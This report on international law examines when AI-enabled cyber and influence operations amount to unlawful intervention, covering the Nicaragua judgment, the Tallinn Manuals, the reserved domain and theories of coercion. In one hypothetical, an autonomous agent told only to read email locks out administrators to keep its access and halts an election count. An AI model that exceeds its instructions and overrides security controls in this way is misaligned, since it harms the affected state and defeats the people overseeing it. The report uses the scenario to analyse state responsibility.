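# When AI-enabled operations count as intervention in another state's internal affairs

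## What does the rule against intervention forbid, and where does it come from?

International law forbids a state to interfere coercively in matters that another state may decide for itself. Lawyers call this the principle of non-intervention. Russia's treatment of Ukraine is a clear breach. Each state may choose its own allies, but Russia tried to force Ukraine to give up its ambition to join NATO by threatening to invade, and invaded when Ukraine refused.

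The rule also covers conduct far short of war, where its limits are less clear. An intelligence service might use an AI system to break into another state's electoral commission and scramble the voter register, or to fill that state's social media with thousands of invented citizens arguing for one candidate. Both operations target an election, which governments regularly cite as a matter for the state concerned alone. Scrambling the register looks coercive, because the state can no longer hold the vote it planned. The invented citizens are harder to classify, because persuading people, even dishonestly, is not obviously the same as coercing a state.

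### A rule of custom

No treaty binds all states not to intervene in each other's internal affairs. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter forbids intervention in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but the drafters wrote that clause to restrain the United Nations itself. Mingashang (2025), in *The principle of non-intervention in international law*, argues that if the organisation may not intervene, its members may not either. Regional treaties restrict their members directly. The Charter of the Organization of American States bars economic or political coercion meant to force another state's sovereign will, and the African Union's founding treaty forbids members to interfere in each other's internal affairs. Such treaties bind only the states that joined them, so between a European state and an Asian one, for example, the rule rests on customary law.

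Customary international law forms when states behave in a certain way and believe that the law requires it. Lawyers call the behaviour state practice and the belief *opinio juris*, and a custom needs both. Refraining from arresting foreign ambassadors is a legal custom because governments accept a duty to do so, whereas rolling out red carpets for visiting presidents is only a courtesy because governments don't believe the law requires it. Once a custom exists, it binds even states that never signed a treaty on the subject.

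A ban on intervention can rest on state practice even though states constantly meddle in each other's affairs. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, looked at what states say when others catch them. A government that denies the act or pleads an exception is treating the rule as law. Only a government that openly claims a right to intervene puts the rule itself in question, and no state today denies that the rule exists. The same reasoning weakens the rule for economic pressure. Western governments impose sanctions openly and insist that they may, which makes it hard to find a custom against sanctions in general.

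### The Nicaragua judgment

The 1986 case was *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, and it is still the leading authority. In the early 1980s the United States set out to pressure Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. It financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting to overthrow that government. It laid mines in Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports and oil installations. It also stopped economic aid, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua sued. A reservation in the United States' acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction kept the judges from applying the UN Charter and the Charter of the Organization of American States. They therefore had to work out what custom alone required, which is a large part of why the judgment matters outside the Americas.

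Paragraph 205 contains the definition that nearly everyone now starts from. First, the interference must bear on matters that a state's sovereignty entitles it to decide freely, which lawyers call the *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain. The Court's examples were the choice of a political, economic, social and cultural system and the making of foreign policy. Second, the interference must use coercion, which the Court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention. The Court did not define coercion and observed only that it is particularly obvious where a state uses force, either directly or by supporting armed groups inside another state. States and scholars have argued over the word's meaning ever since.

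The Court held that financing, training, arming and supplying the contras, and giving them intelligence and logistical support, clearly breached the non-intervention rule. It said that strictly humanitarian aid would not be a breach if it went to everyone in need and not just one side. The Court was "unable to regard" the economic measures as a breach of the customary rule, though it found that the embargo broke a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries.

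The judges dealt with the economic measures briefly, and the result is a little awkward, because an embargo can hurt a country far more than a modest subsidy to rebels, yet only the subsidy counted as intervention. Mingashang points out that the Court found only that the measures before it were not intervention, and did not exclude economic measures in principle. The judgment can fairly be read to mean that the size of the harm does not settle whether an act is intervention, since paying people to bring down a government by force is coercive even when the sums are small.

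### The Friendly Relations Declaration

The Court relied on the Friendly Relations Declaration, a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1970, to determine the content of the customary rule. The first of the Declaration's two relevant paragraphs rules out intervention in another state's internal or external affairs, whether a state acts alone or with others, by direct or indirect means, and whatever its motive. It also condemns armed intervention and every other form of interference or attempted threat against a state's personality or its political, economic and cultural elements.

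Under the second paragraph, no state may use, or encourage the use of, economic, political or other measures to coerce another state into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights and to secure advantages from it. Nor may a state organise, assist, finance, incite or tolerate subversive, terrorist or armed activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another state's regime, or interfere in another state's civil strife. The word "tolerate" extends the duty to a government that merely lets others carry out such activities.

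General Assembly resolutions do not bind states by themselves. The Declaration carries unusual weight because states negotiated it expressly to restate the law, and because Western governments that opposed other resolutions on intervention accepted it. Mingashang's list of those other resolutions includes general declarations of 1965 and 1981, a long series on economic coercion of developing countries, and another series, starting in 1989, on non-interference in electoral processes. This repetition shows that states care about the subject, but not that they agree on what the words cover. The Declaration explicitly names economic measures, yet sixteen years later the Court declined to condemn an embargo. In 1993 the UN Secretary-General acknowledged that there was no clear consensus on when coercive economic measures are improper.

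Mingashang searched the practice of UN organs and found no decision with a general definition of "intervention", the central term. Some government representatives held that it meant "dictatorial interference", an old phrase for one state giving orders to another. Under a competing view from the 1950s, interference could be unlawful without any dictation. In 1986 the Court required coercion, which favours the narrower reading, at least for the customary rule between states.

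### Force above, sovereignty below

Breaching the non-intervention rule is less serious than breaching the ban on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, but more serious than breaching what lawyers call the sovereignty rule. The sovereignty rule is a separate duty not to violate another state's territory or governmental functions, and a state can breach it without coercion. Whether this duty applies to cyber operations is disputed, and the United Kingdom is the most prominent government to deny that it does.

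One act can break more than one of these rules. In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court found that arming and training the contras was both a use of force and an intervention, while merely sending them money was an intervention but not a use of force. The attacks on ports and oil installations were a use of force and also infringed Nicaragua's territorial sovereignty. In 2005, the Court likewise found that Uganda's military operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had violated Congolese sovereignty and interfered in Congolese internal affairs, and were grave enough to count as a serious breach of the ban on force.

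The rules on the ladder protect different things, so they don't form a single scale of harm. The rule against intervention protects a state's freedom to choose. Police officers who secretly arrest a fugitive abroad violate the other state's sovereignty without putting pressure on any of its policies. A government can also coerce another without entering its territory, by making a threat in a meeting or sending code from a server at home.

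### Only states can break it

The non-intervention rule applies between states. A criminal gang that freezes a foreign ministry's computers commits crimes under national law but does not breach this rule, and neither does a technology company that campaigns in a foreign election on its own behalf. Mingashang's proposed study could include multinational corporations and international financial institutions, on the ground that the conditions they impose can amount to coercion. That would be a change to the law, which currently requires an injured government to identify a state behind the act.

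The general framework comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Commission is the UN body of jurists charged with codifying and developing international law. Under the Articles, a state commits a wrongful act only when the law treats the conduct as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution, and the conduct breaches a duty the state owes. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras but refused to attribute everything the contras did to the United States.

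AI makes the question of attribution harder to ignore. An AI system is not a state, an official or a legal person, so the law cannot hold it responsible. Responsibility depends on the link between what the system did and a state's organs or agents, and that link varies greatly with how people use the system.

### Three situations

In this report, an AI-enabled operation is a cyber or influence operation in which AI does a substantial part of the work. An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to change what people in another state believe or how they vote. A government might use one to upset a referendum in a neighbouring country, for example. An AI-enabled operation can involve any degree of human direction, but the degree matters.

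In the simplest case, a state's officers use AI as a tool. They pick the targets, a language model drafts deceptive emails and writes some of the code, and an officer decides what to send and when. The speed and scale may be new, but a person chose each step that matters, so a lawyer can analyse the operation much as if the officers had typed everything themselves.

Now suppose the officers give the job to an autonomous agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. They instruct it to stop the neighbour's electoral commission from publishing the result on time. The agent finds a weakness, breaks in and disables the database that holds the count. No human chose the database or the method, but the state chose the goal and the agent kept to it.

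The situation is different again if the officers want only to read the commission's email, and tell the agent to collect messages and touch nothing else. When a security measure is about to cut off its access, the agent locks the administrators out and halts the count. The neighbour suffers the same harm as in the deliberate operation, but the agent exceeded its instructions, and nobody ordered or wanted the result. This raises two hard questions that barely arise in the first situation, namely whether the rule requires intent and whether a state is responsible for an agent that exceeds its orders.

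Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, writes in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026) that AI has already made cyber activities faster and more autonomous. As people direct fewer of the steps, more operations will resemble the second and third versions of the referendum story.

### Where to find the law on cyber operations

No treaty specifies how the non-intervention rule applies to computers, and no international court has applied it to a cyber operation. Legal advisers instead rely on three kinds of material that carry quite unequal weight.

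The reports of UN expert groups have the broadest backing. Panels of government experts have met on and off since 2004, and in 2015 and 2021 they agreed that the non-intervention rule governs states' use of information technology. The General Assembly endorsed the results. In July 2025, a working group open to all UN members adopted its final report by consensus. According to Digital Watch, it handed the subject to a permanent "Global Mechanism" that was due to hold its first organisational session by March 2026. Consensus on this scale makes it very difficult for a government to argue that cyber operations fall outside the rule. The experts agreed that states must not intervene by digital means, but they did not settle what counts as intervening.

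Advisers turn for detail to the Tallinn Manuals, which are meant to restate existing law rule by rule. They are hosted by the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia. The first edition (2013) dealt with cyber operations serious enough to count as force or to form part of an armed conflict. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) added the everyday incidents below that level, so it is the relevant edition for intervention. It is influential but not binding. According to the CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, the book represents only the views of its nineteen authors, not those of NATO or of any state.

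Michael Schmitt, who directed the second edition of the Tallinn Manual, is leading work on a third. In the University of Reading's announcement, he said one reason for the project was that states were now taking their own positions on how the law applies. Tallinn Manual 3.0 does not appear to have been published yet. Just Security's undated author page for Marko Milanovic lists him as co-general editor and describes the project as ongoing.

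The stands Schmitt had in mind are national positions, which are published statements of how governments think international law applies to cyber operations. Because states make customary law, a state's own account of the law carries more weight than any expert's. Liivoja, discussing the law of armed conflict, regards these positions as at least *opinio juris*, while conceding that their exact legal significance is unsettled. The argument applies easily to non-intervention, because that rule is entirely customary.

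There are two reasons for caution. First, Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states with a published position, fewer than one in five UN members. The University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions* announces a handbook meant to help more governments write one, but most have not yet done so. Second, states conduct cyber operations in secret, so their published views are much easier to collect than evidence of their practice, and both are needed to establish a rule of custom.

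### A possible restatement

The International Law Commission may eventually try to define the rule more precisely. At its 2025 session, it added "The principle of non-intervention in international law" to its long-term programme of work, a list of candidate topics (International Law Commission, *Seventy-sixth Session (2025)*, 2025). Drafting starts only when the Commission moves a topic to its active programme and appoints a special rapporteur, a member who writes the reports that the other members work from.

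Mingashang, the Congolese member who proposed the topic, wants the Commission to clarify what intervention means, which matters belong to the reserved domain and which kinds of pressure are unlawful. Cyber operations appear in the proposal only briefly, as an example of recent conduct that seems at first sight to fall outside the existing criteria. This is in tension with the UN expert reports, which treat the old rule as fully applicable to cyber operations. The two are consistent if Mingashang means that the rule covers cyberspace but the tests for applying it were designed for other kinds of conduct.

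Jalloh (2026), a member of the Commission, writes in *The International Law Commission’s Seventy-Sixth (2025) Session* that some experts may find some of the three topics added in 2025 rather academic, but does not say which. Jalloh argues that the views of states should decide whether any of them goes forward.

On 30 July 2026 the Commission activated one of these candidates, the topic of obligations *erga omnes* (duties that a state owes to the international community as a whole), and appointed Masahiko Asada as special rapporteur. The International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026) shows no such step for non-intervention, which therefore remains a candidate. Two neighbouring subjects, due diligence and compensation for wrongful acts, are further along, and their special rapporteurs both presented first reports in 2026. The UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International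 Law Commission* (2026) records that governments debated the Commission's last two annual reports in the General Assembly's legal committee from 26 to 28 October 2026. The Commission next meets on 26 April 2027, and its members are up for election that year.

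## Which of a state's affairs does the rule protect?

A legal adviser first asks whether the subject of the interference falls within the reserved domain, the matters a state may decide for itself. It usually does, and governments argue much more about coercion. But some subjects fall outside the domain, and even severe pressure on a state over those subjects is not intervention.

### Discretion within the law

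A state's reserved domain consists of the matters on which it keeps some discretion within the limits of international law. Treaties and custom can limit that discretion. A state that has ratified a ban on landmines, for example, may no longer choose to lay them.

Some lawyers have used a narrower test. Chatham House, a London policy institute, points out that *Tallinn Manual 2.0* equates the domain with activity that is "not, in principle, regulated by international law". Taken literally, this would protect almost nothing, because treaties now touch nearly every subject a government deals with. Chatham House gives asylum as a counterexample. Human rights law limits how a state may treat people who seek refuge, but the state still chooses among many lawful policies. Even a state that has broken its human rights obligations normally decides how to remedy the breach.

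Chatham House prefers to drop the term *domaine réservé*, because it traditionally refers to domestic jurisdiction and so leaves out foreign policy, which the Court expressly protected in the Nicaragua judgment. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since lawyers who keep the term generally use it for external affairs too. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* gives the recognition of other states and membership of international organisations as examples.

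The protected domain shrinks as states accept more international obligations. In the early 1920s, France issued decrees that gave French nationality to certain people born in Tunis and Morocco, including some whom Britain regarded as its own subjects. France argued that nationality was a purely domestic matter. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that whether a matter is purely domestic is "an essentially relative question" that depends on the development of international relations, according to Melbourne Law School's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*. Each state could in principle decide nationality for itself, but treaties could limit that freedom, so the dispute was not a purely domestic matter for France.

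Human rights law has since removed much more from the rule's protection, including how a state treats its own citizens, though not every government accepts the extent of this change. Willmer (2023), in *Does Digitalization Reshape the Principle of Non-Intervention?*, notes that at the UN, China and a significant number of other states have defended China's treatment of the Uighurs as a domestic matter. But China has ratified the convention against torture, so it cannot claim to be free to decide whether to allow torture, even if it calls its wider policy in Xinjiang a domestic matter.

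An obligation may also require a state to achieve a result but let it choose how. Suppose a treaty obliges a state to cut its emissions by a third without specifying the means. A neighbour that presses the state to meet the target is enforcing the treaty. If the neighbour insists that the state close a particular coal mine, the pressure concerns a choice the treaty left to the state, and that choice remains within the state's reserved domain.

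### The thirteen demands on Qatar

In June 2017, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt cut ties with Qatar and restricted its trade and flights. They then sent it a list of demands through Kuwait, the mediator. Qatar replied that the demands impinged on its sovereignty, according to DW's *Qatar calls Saudi-led ultimatum unfair* (2017). The table sorts the demands, as printed in The National's *The 13 demands on Qatar*, by the general law that applied to Qatar. It leaves aside any special promises Qatar made to its neighbours.

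| Demand | Was it for Qatar to decide? |
|---|---|
| 1. Curb ties with Iran, and trade with it only as US and international sanctions allow | Yes, except where binding UN sanctions limited the trade |
| 2. Cut ties with the Muslim Brotherhood, ISIL, al-Qaeda and Hezbollah, and declare them terrorist groups | Partly. UN sanctions forbid support for ISIL and al-Qaeda, but do not list the other two |
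| 3. Close Al Jazeera | Yes |
| 4. Close other news outlets that Qatar funds | Yes |
| 5. End the Turkish military presence | Yes |
| 6. Stop funding anyone whom the four states, the US or others have designated as terrorists | Partly. Qatar must not fund terrorism, but need not adopt other states' lists |
| 7. Hand over wanted people and freeze their assets | Mostly. Without a treaty, a state generally decides whom to extradite |
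| 8. Stop interfering abroad, and stop granting citizenship to the four states' wanted nationals | Partly. Non-intervention is a duty, while citizenship is largely Qatar's choice |
| 9. End contact with the four states' political opposition and hand over files on it | Mostly. Qatar may talk to opposition groups but may not back a violent overthrow |
| 10. Pay compensation for losses caused by its policies | No, if unlawful acts by Qatar caused the losses |
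| 11. Align itself with its neighbours militarily, politically, socially and economically | Yes |
| 12. Accept the list within ten days | This is a deadline and has no subject of its own |
| 13. Accept regular audits of its compliance for twelve years | Yes. States have no general duty to accept monitoring |

But Qatar had made special promises in agreements it signed with other Gulf monarchies in Riyadh in 2013 and 2014, which Saudi Arabia later registered with the UN. Under the 2014 supplement, published in the United Nations' *Riyadh Agreement* (2018), the parties may not shelter or support people or media that seek to harm a member of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the monarchies' regional bloc. They must also stop media attacks on Egypt, including those broadcast by Al Jazeera. The National's *Revealed*, a partisan account published in the United Arab Emirates, reports further promises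 not to support the Muslim Brotherhood and to follow a collective direction in foreign policy. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt issue joint statement* (2017), the four states argued that their demands only held Qatar to these promises.

The argument holds for some of the demands. Qatar had given up its freedom to broadcast attacks on Egypt, and apparently its freedom to support the Brotherhood. But promising to stop certain broadcasts did not commit it to closing the broadcaster. The 2014 supplement does not mention Iran or the Turkish base, and a pledge to follow a collective direction is too vague to determine which foreign troops Qatar may host. Egypt's position is even weaker, because the UN record does not list it as a party.

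No court has ruled on which of the demands concerned matters that were Qatar's to decide. In a case about the flight restrictions, decided by the International Court of Justice in 2020, the four blockading states said they were responding to Qatar's breach of the Riyadh agreements. The Court let Qatar's complaint proceed before the UN's civil aviation body without deciding whether Qatar had breached them. Applying the reserved domain test does not really require classifying every demand. The four states attached their pressure to the whole list, and at least some of the items, such as the Turkish base, were Qatar's to decide, even if other demands were legitimate.

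### Pressure to obey the law

The rule protects only choices that a state has a right to make, so pressing a state to abandon a course of action it has no right to choose is not intervention. For example, Western governments have cut Russia off from much of their trade and finance since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. International law forbids the invasion, so Russia has no right to continue it. Sanctions aimed at ending the invasion are therefore not intervention, even if they are coercive.

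The sanctions could still be unlawful for other reasons. A trade restriction may break a trade agreement, for instance, and the state imposing it would have to justify it as a countermeasure. That state can also demand only what the obligation requires. If Western governments kept the same sanctions in place until Russia adopted a new constitution, they would be pressuring it over its political system, which is clearly within the reserved domain.

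This reading gives considerable room to governments that appoint themselves enforcers. They may be wrong about what the law requires. The usual answer is that they act at their own risk, because if the target did not have the obligation they were enforcing, the pressure concerned a matter it was free to decide and may be intervention. The reserved-domain test also does not limit how much harm they inflict, so those limits have to come from other rules, such as those on human rights and trade.

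The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), which allows the EU to respond to economic coercion, takes much the same approach. Its preamble treats such coercion above a certain threshold as unlawful when a country uses it to seek conduct that the target "is not obliged to perform under international law" and that falls within the target's sovereignty. But the preamble also directs EU institutions to consider whether the pressure serves an internationally recognised cause, such as fighting climate change. This test is looser because a state can have good environmental reasons to press another that has broken no obligation. As of January 2026 the EU had never used the regulation, according to Sidley's *The EU’s “Trade Bazooka”* (2026), so there is no practice to show how the EU would apply the test.

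### The system attacked and the decision targeted

In a cyber operation, the reserved domain is the area of activity that the attacker is trying to coerce, whatever machine it attacks on the way. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, calls it a common misunderstanding to ask instead whether the computer that was hit belongs to that domain.

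Schmitt's example is a state that secretly uses autonomous ransomware, software that locks a victim's systems until the victim meets a demand, against another state's only international port. If the attacker only wants money, it is behaving like a criminal and is not trying to coerce the victim on any matter in the reserved domain. But an attack with the same code, on the same port and with the same damage, could instead be meant to force the victim to ship its goods through the attacker's own logistics network. That operation would target trade policy, which is the victim's to decide.

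The adviser therefore needs evidence of why the attacker acted. A ransom note is poor evidence, because a state with a political aim could demand money as cover. An attack made only for money is also harder to classify if the government runs the port, because the government then loses control of a public service while the systems are locked, as well as facing a ransom demand. Whether this counts as intervention depends on how one defines coercion and on whether the attacker must intend the loss of control.

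The same approach helps when the servers are abroad. Schmitt mentions Estonian government data stored in Luxembourg, and considers it unsettled whether an attack there would violate Estonia's sovereignty. The location should matter less for the non-intervention rule, because Estonia is entitled to decide how to run its public administration wherever the servers are.

### Matters that AI-enabled operations are likely to touch

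Elections are the clearest example of a protected internal affair. A Dutch position in the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN research institute's database, gives national elections as an example, as does the Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace*. Brazil places elections "at the core" of a state's internal affairs. Another government's statement in the portal describes the rule more narrowly, as traditionally covering "core internal affairs" such as economic policy, but shares other states' concern about elections. Human rights treaties set some limits on a state's control over its elections. A state that has promised to hold periodic elections may not be free to cancel them indefinitely, but it still chooses its electoral system and counts its own votes. Whether lying to voters is coercive is a separate question.

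A state's pandemic response is almost as clearly protected. Schmitt lists crisis management among the matters that unambiguously belong to the domain, and suggests that using autonomous cyber tools to disrupt a pandemic response might breach the rule. Again, the protection does not cover what the state has promised to do. World Health Organization rules oblige states to report certain outbreaks, so pressing a government to report one of them is not intervention. Pressing it to buy a particular vaccine, however, concerns its own policy.

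University teaching is more contested. Schmitt places it in the reserved domain because international law generally leaves states free to regulate it, even at private universities. On this view, an AI agent that shut down a country's universities could breach the rule if the other elements were present. But Canada's 2022 position, which the CCDCOE reproduces, ties the domain to "inherently sovereign functions", a description that hardly fits lecturing at a private university. Chatham House likewise holds that harm to individuals or companies is not enough unless it affects the state's exercise of its own powers. It notes that when Britain and the United States blamed Iran in 2018 for deceptive emails sent to private universities, companies and charities, neither alleged a breach of international law. This is weak evidence about teaching, because stealing data from a university does not stop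 its classes. The safest conclusion is that the rule protects education policy, but that an attack on a single private university probably isn't aimed at anything the state decides.

A state is mostly free to write its own rules for AI firms and online platforms. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives the similar example of one state coercing another into adopting a law on the liability of internet servers. A state's choice of suppliers is also among its internal affairs. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, contrasts the EU, where a proposed law would restrict foreign cloud providers from handling sensitive work, with Malaysia, which hosts both American and Chinese data centres. Each is a policy choice that another state might want to reverse. Willmer recounts that Germany made a similar claim about energy infrastructure when it objected to US sanctions on the Nord Stream 2 gas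 pipeline as interference in its internal affairs.

Trade agreements and human rights law limit which affairs the rule protects. If a ban on foreign cloud providers breaks a trade agreement, pressure to lift the ban is not intervention. A state is also not free to order AI firms to suppress speech that human rights law protects. Just Security gives the example of Thailand, where restrictions on political speech violate the country's treaty obligations and will probably carry over into AI systems. Schmitt likewise concludes that an operation that defeats another state's attempt to block lawful speech online is not intervention, though he warns that it might breach the sovereignty rule. The hard cases are restrictions whose lawfulness is disputed, because human rights treaties allow some limits on speech and governments disagree about how far these go.

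Privately owned data centres are the most difficult item on this list. One building may hold a tax authority's records, a hospital's appointment system and a video game. The tax records remain part of the state's affairs even when a company owns the building, and an AI agent sent to stop tax collection targets a government decision even if it attacks only the company's machines. If the attacker wants to ruin the game company and the tax system also fails, the link to the reserved domain is much weaker.

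Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem suggests that such designations may affect how the sovereignty rule applies. Under the non-intervention rule, a designation is better treated as evidence that other states had notice that public services depend on the data centre. It does not mean that every attack on one of the data centre's tenants interferes with the state's choices.

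Governments' reactions to past attacks offer only rough guidance. Chatham House finds that states have alleged breaches of international law only where an operation had practical effects on a state's ability to exercise its powers. When Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya, destructive software that hit Ukraine's government, banks and energy companies, it said the attack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty. Britain called the WannaCry ransomware, which it attributed to North Korean actors, a criminal use of cyberspace. But WannaCry also disrupted Britain's public hospitals, so disruption to public services can't by itself explain why the two statements differ.

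## What makes interference coercive?

Even if a matter falls within a state's reserved domain, an adviser must still show that the other state used coercion. Budzianowska (2025), in *The Development of the Principle of Non-Intervention in International Jurisprudence*, treats coercion as the legal threshold that turns influence into unlawful interference. Yet no treaty, UN resolution or judgment defines the word for the purposes of the non-intervention rule. Political agreements are no more precise. The Helsinki Final Act, which European and North American states signed in 1975, rules out "any other act of military, or of political, economic or other coercion" (quoted in Mingashang), but it doesn't explain what these kinds of coercion have in common.

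Coercion has different meanings in other branches of international law. A treaty is void if one state obtained it by unlawfully threatening or using force against the other, but not if it did so by threatening to cut off trade. A threat against the negotiator personally can also void a treaty, even if the threat is non-violent. The Articles on State Responsibility hold a state responsible for a wrongful act that it coerced another state into committing. The International Law Commission set a high standard for this, requiring that the coerced state had no effective choice, but accepted that serious economic pressure could meet it. An embargo might therefore be coercion under one of these rules and not under another, and neither rule determines whether it is intervention.

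Lawyers agree that threatening to invade and paying rebels are coercive, and that persuasion is not. Suppose American officials warn an ally that Chinese equipment in its phone network is a security risk. They are trying to influence a decision that belongs to the ally, but only by giving it a reason. Lawyers disagree about whether it becomes coercion if the officials also threaten to stop sharing intelligence unless the ally removes the equipment.

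These disagreements involve two ideas of coercion. A state can pressure another into changing a decision, or it can stop the other from carrying out a decision it has already made. The two ideas are compatible, and an act may be coercive in either sense.

### Coercion-as-extortion

In the more familiar kind, coercion-as-extortion, one state makes a demand, threatens to harm the other if it refuses, and sometimes carries out the threat. Only the demand has to concern the reserved domain. If a state threatens its neighbour's fruit exports to make it leave an alliance, nobody needs to show that fruit exports are a protected matter. The neighbour can still refuse, but doing so exposes it to the threatened harm. A demand with no threat behind it is never coercive, even if it is harshly worded.

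An attempt at extortion can end in four ways. The victim may give in to the threat alone, or it may refuse and nothing happens. If the other state carries out the threat, the victim may give in to stop the harm, or it may hold out. Cuba held out against the American embargo for more than half a century. Qatar resisted its neighbours until they dropped their thirteen demands, and Ukraine refused Russia's demands before and after the invasion of 2022.

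All four outcomes should count as coercion. The rule protects a state's freedom to decide, and a serious threat interferes with that freedom whatever the state finally decides. If only successful coercion counted, a state that resisted successfully would lose the rule's protection. Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, applied this argument to cyber operations. If success were required, the same attack could be intervention against a state with weak defences but not against a state with strong ones, and the well-defended state might then have no right to respond with countermeasures.

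*The principle of non-intervention* (Jamnejad and Wood, 2009), a widely followed account, holds that pressure a state can reasonably resist is not intervention. Webb (2022), in *The Meaning and Significance in International Law of Non-Inter(ference/vention)*, contrasts this with the view of Harriet Moynihan, who wrote the Chatham House paper, that coercive behaviour need not succeed. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because whether a state could reasonably have resisted depends on how heavy the pressure was, which a lawyer can assess without knowing whether the state gave in.

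A threat can also be coercive if it is a bluff. In late 2021, many observers thought Russia had massed troops on Ukraine's border only to win concessions. If they had been right and Ukraine had given way, Russia would still have coerced Ukraine, because Russia would have intended the threat to change Ukraine's decision and Ukraine would have had good reason to believe it.

### How serious must the threat be?

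States constantly make demands of each other and threaten consequences if they are refused. Greece obstructed its northern neighbour's entry into NATO and the European Union for years because it objected to the name Macedonia. Turkey made Sweden's entry into NATO conditional on several concessions, including the extradition of about a hundred people it called terrorists. If every such threat were coercive, much ordinary bargaining would be illegal, so a definition of coercion as extortion needs a threshold of harm. Lawyers have proposed basing that threshold on force, the violation of rights, or severity.

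The force threshold is the narrowest. It covers force and the few other acts that states have specifically agreed to treat as coercive, chiefly support for rebels. Ori Pomson, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, defends a view of this kind. According to Webb, Pomson would apply the rule only to force, support for the violent overthrow of a government and perhaps, under a recent ban, hampering elections or manipulating their results. The argument for this threshold is that customary international law rests on what states accept, and Western states in particular have generally refused to accept anything wider.

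But the UN Charter already forbids states to threaten or use force, so a rule this narrow would add little. And if states had to agree separately on each kind of coercion, the rule could not cover a new technique until most governments had spoken about it, and most have yet to publish a position on cyber operations. Legal rules do not usually work like this. States never listed every act that counts as force, yet they apply the ban on force to weapons invented after they wrote the Charter.

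Under a violation-of-rights threshold, a state coerces another when it tries to extract a concession by committing or threatening an act against that state or its nationals that would be unlawful anyway. In December 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. China then detained two Canadians on apparently invented charges to make Canada release her. The detentions violated the two men's human rights, so using them to pressure Canada was also coercion of Canada. Iran's detention of two British-Iranians to make Britain pay a £400 million debt was just as abusive, but the case is less clear. Britain did not dispute that it owed the money, so it is doubtful that the demand concerned a matter Britain was free to decide.

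This threshold is relatively easy to apply, because lawyers can look up the other rules. It also covers some threats that no other rule forbids. A state that threatens to wipe the computers of a neighbour's hospitals has not yet violated the neighbour's sovereignty, but it has already intervened if it ties the threat to a demand about the neighbour's policies. Apart from such threats, the threshold covers only what is already illegal. A rich state that pays half of a poor neighbour's budget can usually stop paying without breaking any law, so it could dictate the neighbour's foreign policy by threatening to stop, and this would not count as coercion. The threshold also depends on other rules that are themselves disputed. A lawyer who agrees with Britain that no sovereignty rule applies to cyber operations will find fewer cyber threats coercive than a lawyer who disagrees.

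The severity threshold depends on how much the victim stands to lose, and the harm need not be unlawful. Blackmail law in many countries is similar. Someone who learns of a neighbour's affair may lawfully tell the neighbour's spouse, and may lawfully ask the neighbour for money, but commits a crime by offering silence in exchange for the money. Severity also fits the way extortion works, because the more a state would lose by refusing, the less free its choice is. Severity has to be assessed for each victim, since a loss of trade that would hardly affect the United States could ruin San Marino.

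This threshold is vague, as critics say, but lawyers already judge whether an attack amounts to force by its scale and effects. State practice is a more serious problem. The American embargo on Cuba is severe by any plausible measure, and its purpose was to change Cuba's system of government, so it would count as intervention if severity were enough. Neither the Nicaragua judgment nor the practice of states that impose sanctions supports that conclusion.

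Defenders of the severity threshold can explain part of this practice. The Friendly Relations Declaration forbids intervention "for any reason whatever", so a government that wants to punish another for aggression or torture cannot admit to coercion and then justify it. Instead, it denies that its sanctions are coercive. It does not need to deny this when the pressure concerns a matter outside the reserved domain, as the sanctions on Russia do.

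This explanation does not help with Cuba, because Cuba was free to refuse the changes the United States wanted. Severity is the most coherent threshold, since it measures what makes extortion work, but states have not clearly accepted it for economic pressure. The European Union's regulation on economic coercion also uses a threshold of seriousness, which suggests that Western governments are more willing to accept such a threshold when they are the targets.

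### Coercion-as-control

Some acts that nearly everyone regards as intervention involve no demand. Suppose a state breaks into its neighbour's electoral computers and changes the totals so that the losing candidate is declared the winner. It has not asked the neighbour for anything, and it hopes the neighbour never finds out. Treating coercion as extortion cannot explain why this is coercive. The natural explanation is that the state prevented the voters' choice from taking effect.

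Coercion-as-control means taking away a state's ability to carry out its own choice on a matter reserved to it. Police coerce people in the same sense when they lock someone in a cell or freeze a bank account. They may want nothing from the person, but the person cannot leave or spend the money.

The usual authority for this account is *Oppenheim's International Law*, a British treatise that government lawyers often cite. It says interference must be forcible, dictatorial or otherwise coercive, "depriving the state intervened against of control over the matter in question". Webb compared the editions and found that this wording first appeared in the ninth, which Robert Jennings and Arthur Watts edited. That edition came out in 1992, six years after the Nicaragua judgment. Earlier editions used only the phrase "dictatorial interference", and Jamnejad and Wood quote Judge Schwebel using nearly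 the same phrase in his Nicaragua dissent. In Webb's view, the editors changed the definition by mere assertion. The treatise is therefore weak evidence that states had accepted coercion-as-control, and the account has to rest on examples.

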